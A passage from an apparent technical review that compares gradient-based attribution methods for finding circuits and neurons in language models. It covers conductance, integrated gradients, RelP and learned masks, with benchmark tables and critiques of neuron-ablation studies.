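| Attribution patching | Components | .29 | .28 | .32 | .69 | .69 | .45 |
| IG-inputs | Components | .19 | .18 | .33 | .67 | .67 | .41 |
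| Random order | Connections | .74 | .75 | .74 | .74 | .74 | .74 |

RelP ties with plain attribution patching on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method. They report the best of several RelP variants, while the other results come from the original benchmark paper. Averaging gradients along a path brings a small gain for components and no clear gain for connections. The choice between ranking components and ranking connections affects results here far more than the choice among these scores.

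Conductance is missing from this benchmark too, and Arora and colleagues didn't add it.

### Conductance against learned masks

*Matryoshka attribution* includes conductance, but its main subject is a method that learns a ranking instead of deriving it from a formula. Every component has an adjustable score. At each training step, the method draws a budget k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k. It uses these weights to mix each component's own value with its value on the counterfactual, then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model's output still favors the original answer. Components that are useful even in small circuits end up near the top of the ranking.

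The paper uses the same benchmark, with 12 combinations of task and model, but reports a different measure. This is the area under the faithfulness curve (CPR), where higher counts as better. A second measure, compactness, asks how often the reduced model still prefers the original answer, and gives more weight to small circuits. These are the averages on the validation examples when each method ranks components:

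| Score | Points on the path | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | .46 | .15 |
| RelP | 1 | .72 | .26 |
| IG-inputs | 5 | .82 | .29 |
| Conductance | 5 | .83 | .29 |
| IG-inputs | 10 | 1.30 | .47 |
| IG-inputs | 30 | 1.29 | .46 |
| Learned mask | – | 2.06 | .48 |

The paper concludes that conductance and IG-inputs strongly agree in practice, and suggests that units in language models change at a fairly steady rate along the path. The two methods' average scores are consistent with this, but their scores on individual tasks differ more. With Llama, conductance scores .62 and IG-inputs .39 on the names task, while on addition they score .26 and .48. The similar averages therefore don't mean that the two methods produce the same ranking.

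A bigger problem is that the paper tested conductance with only five points, which was too few for IG-inputs. Going from five points to ten raised the IG-inputs score by .48, and going to 30 added nothing more. On the names task with Qwen, both methods scored .25 with five points, about what a random order gets, while IG-inputs reached 1.37 with ten. Conductance might improve as much, or the two methods' scores might differ once the approximation is good. In the example with y1 = x² and y2 = x, a right-hand sum with five points gives conductances of .76 and .44, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The comparison needs repeating with ten or more points before anyone treats the two methods as interchangeable.

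Averaging gradients also works better here than using a single gradient. Ten-point IG-inputs has nearly three times the CPR of attribution patching, although the two were close in the tests by Arora and colleagues. RelP, which did best in those tests, also falls well behind here. Aryaman Arora is the first author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with RelP is an unlikely cause. The papers differ in what they rank and how they measure success. Freezing the attention weights explains little of RelP's weaker result, since a version that let gradients through them reached only .85.

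### What a CPR above 1 means

Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The learned mask's CPR of 2.06 means that, averaged over sizes, its circuits favour the original answer about twice as strongly as the full model does. When the method ranks connections instead of components, the average rises to 6.59. *Matryoshka attribution* adds compactness because CPR has no upper limit and large circuits dominate it.

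This resembles the BERT experiment in which reduced models became more accurate than the model they were supposed to explain. The training favors masks that remove anything supporting the other answer. That is useful if the goal is a strong effect from a few components, but it makes the circuit a worse description of the original model.

On compactness, the learned mask leads ten-point IG-inputs by only .48 to .47 for components and trails it for connections, with an average of .83 against .94. A variant that trains more often on small budgets closes most of that gap. The learned mask's very large lead in CPR doesn't mean that it is equally far ahead at finding small circuits.

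The mathematics helps to explain what the learning adds. All the scores start out equal, so at the first step every component has the same weight, t = k/N, where N is the number of components. Let e_j(t) be component j's gradient at that point times the difference between its own value and its counterfactual value. The average first change in its score is then proportional to

∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · (e_j(t) − average of e over all components) dt

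This is a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path and then subtracts the average over components. The paper compares it to IG-inputs rather than conductance. For units in a single layer, it is even closer to IG-activations, because every unit then moves in a straight line between its two values.

Later steps depart from this path because components with high scores keep more of their own values. To isolate the effect of learning the mask, the paper also ranks components without updating it. This gives a CPR of 1.33 and a compactness of .47, almost the same as ten-point IG-inputs, so the learning accounts for nearly all of the gain in CPR and hardly affects compactness.

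Attribution patching does much better on single MLP neurons. On eight agreement and arithmetic tasks in Llama, its average CPR is 1.49, compared with 1.47 for ten-point IG-inputs, about 0.25 for a random order and 6.2 for the learned mask. The paper reports that for larger components, the weaker gradient methods go wrong mainly on whole MLP blocks. This may be because one gradient estimates the effect of replacing a single neuron reasonably well, but is less accurate when thousands are replaced together.

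### What neuron studies compute

That result is reassuring for studies of single neurons, because many of them use gradient times activation. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* shows how they came to use it. The paper starts from conductance, but describes it as moving a neuron's own activation in a straight line from a reference value. That describes the knowledge-neuron formula, which the paper presents as an adaptation of conductance. It then follows work on social bias by Yang and colleagues (2024) and replaces the integral with one gradient. The score it finally computes is

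A_j = y_j · ∂P(answer | question)/∂y_j

These steps changed the score from a measure of a neuron's share of a change in the output to an estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. That estimate suits the experiment, which goes on to set the chosen neurons to zero. But the results provide no evidence about conductance, even though the paper cites it as the origin of the method.

The study averages the score over training questions and switches off the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 78.8 per cent to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 72.6 per cent. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still get about half of them right. Zero accuracy suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so some of the neurons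 probably help it to answer in the required form.

The overlap between tasks fits this reading. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons chosen for a task were chosen for all seven. When the study excluded such shared neurons, suppressing a task's remaining neurons mainly harmed that task.

Yamamoto and colleagues compute the same product to find neurons that hold cultural knowledge, but they deal with this problem in advance. They score each neuron once on questions about everyday life in 16 countries and once on the same answer options without the question, then subtract the second score from the first. A neuron that only helps to pick an option in the right format should get similar scores both times. They also discard neurons that respond strongly to country names in a simple reading exercise. Suppressing the remaining neurons, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, lowered performance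 on cultural tests by up to 30 per cent and had little effect on general language tests. The subtraction probably contributed more to this result than a better gradient formula would have.

Their method also keeps only each neuron's highest score at any token, which makes the score less like an estimate of the effect of ablation. If a neuron scores 1 at one token and −3 at another, its final score is 1, although switching it off at both tokens would be expected to raise the probability of the answer.

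Yamamoto and colleagues also weight each question by the probability of the correct answer, which is intended to make confident answers count for more. But the score already contains the gradient of that probability, which shrinks as the model becomes certain. If the answer is a single token, the gradient is proportional to P(1 − P), and multiplying by the weight gives P²(1 − P). This is about 15 times smaller at P = 0.99 than at P = 0.6, so the most confident answers count for very little despite the weighting.
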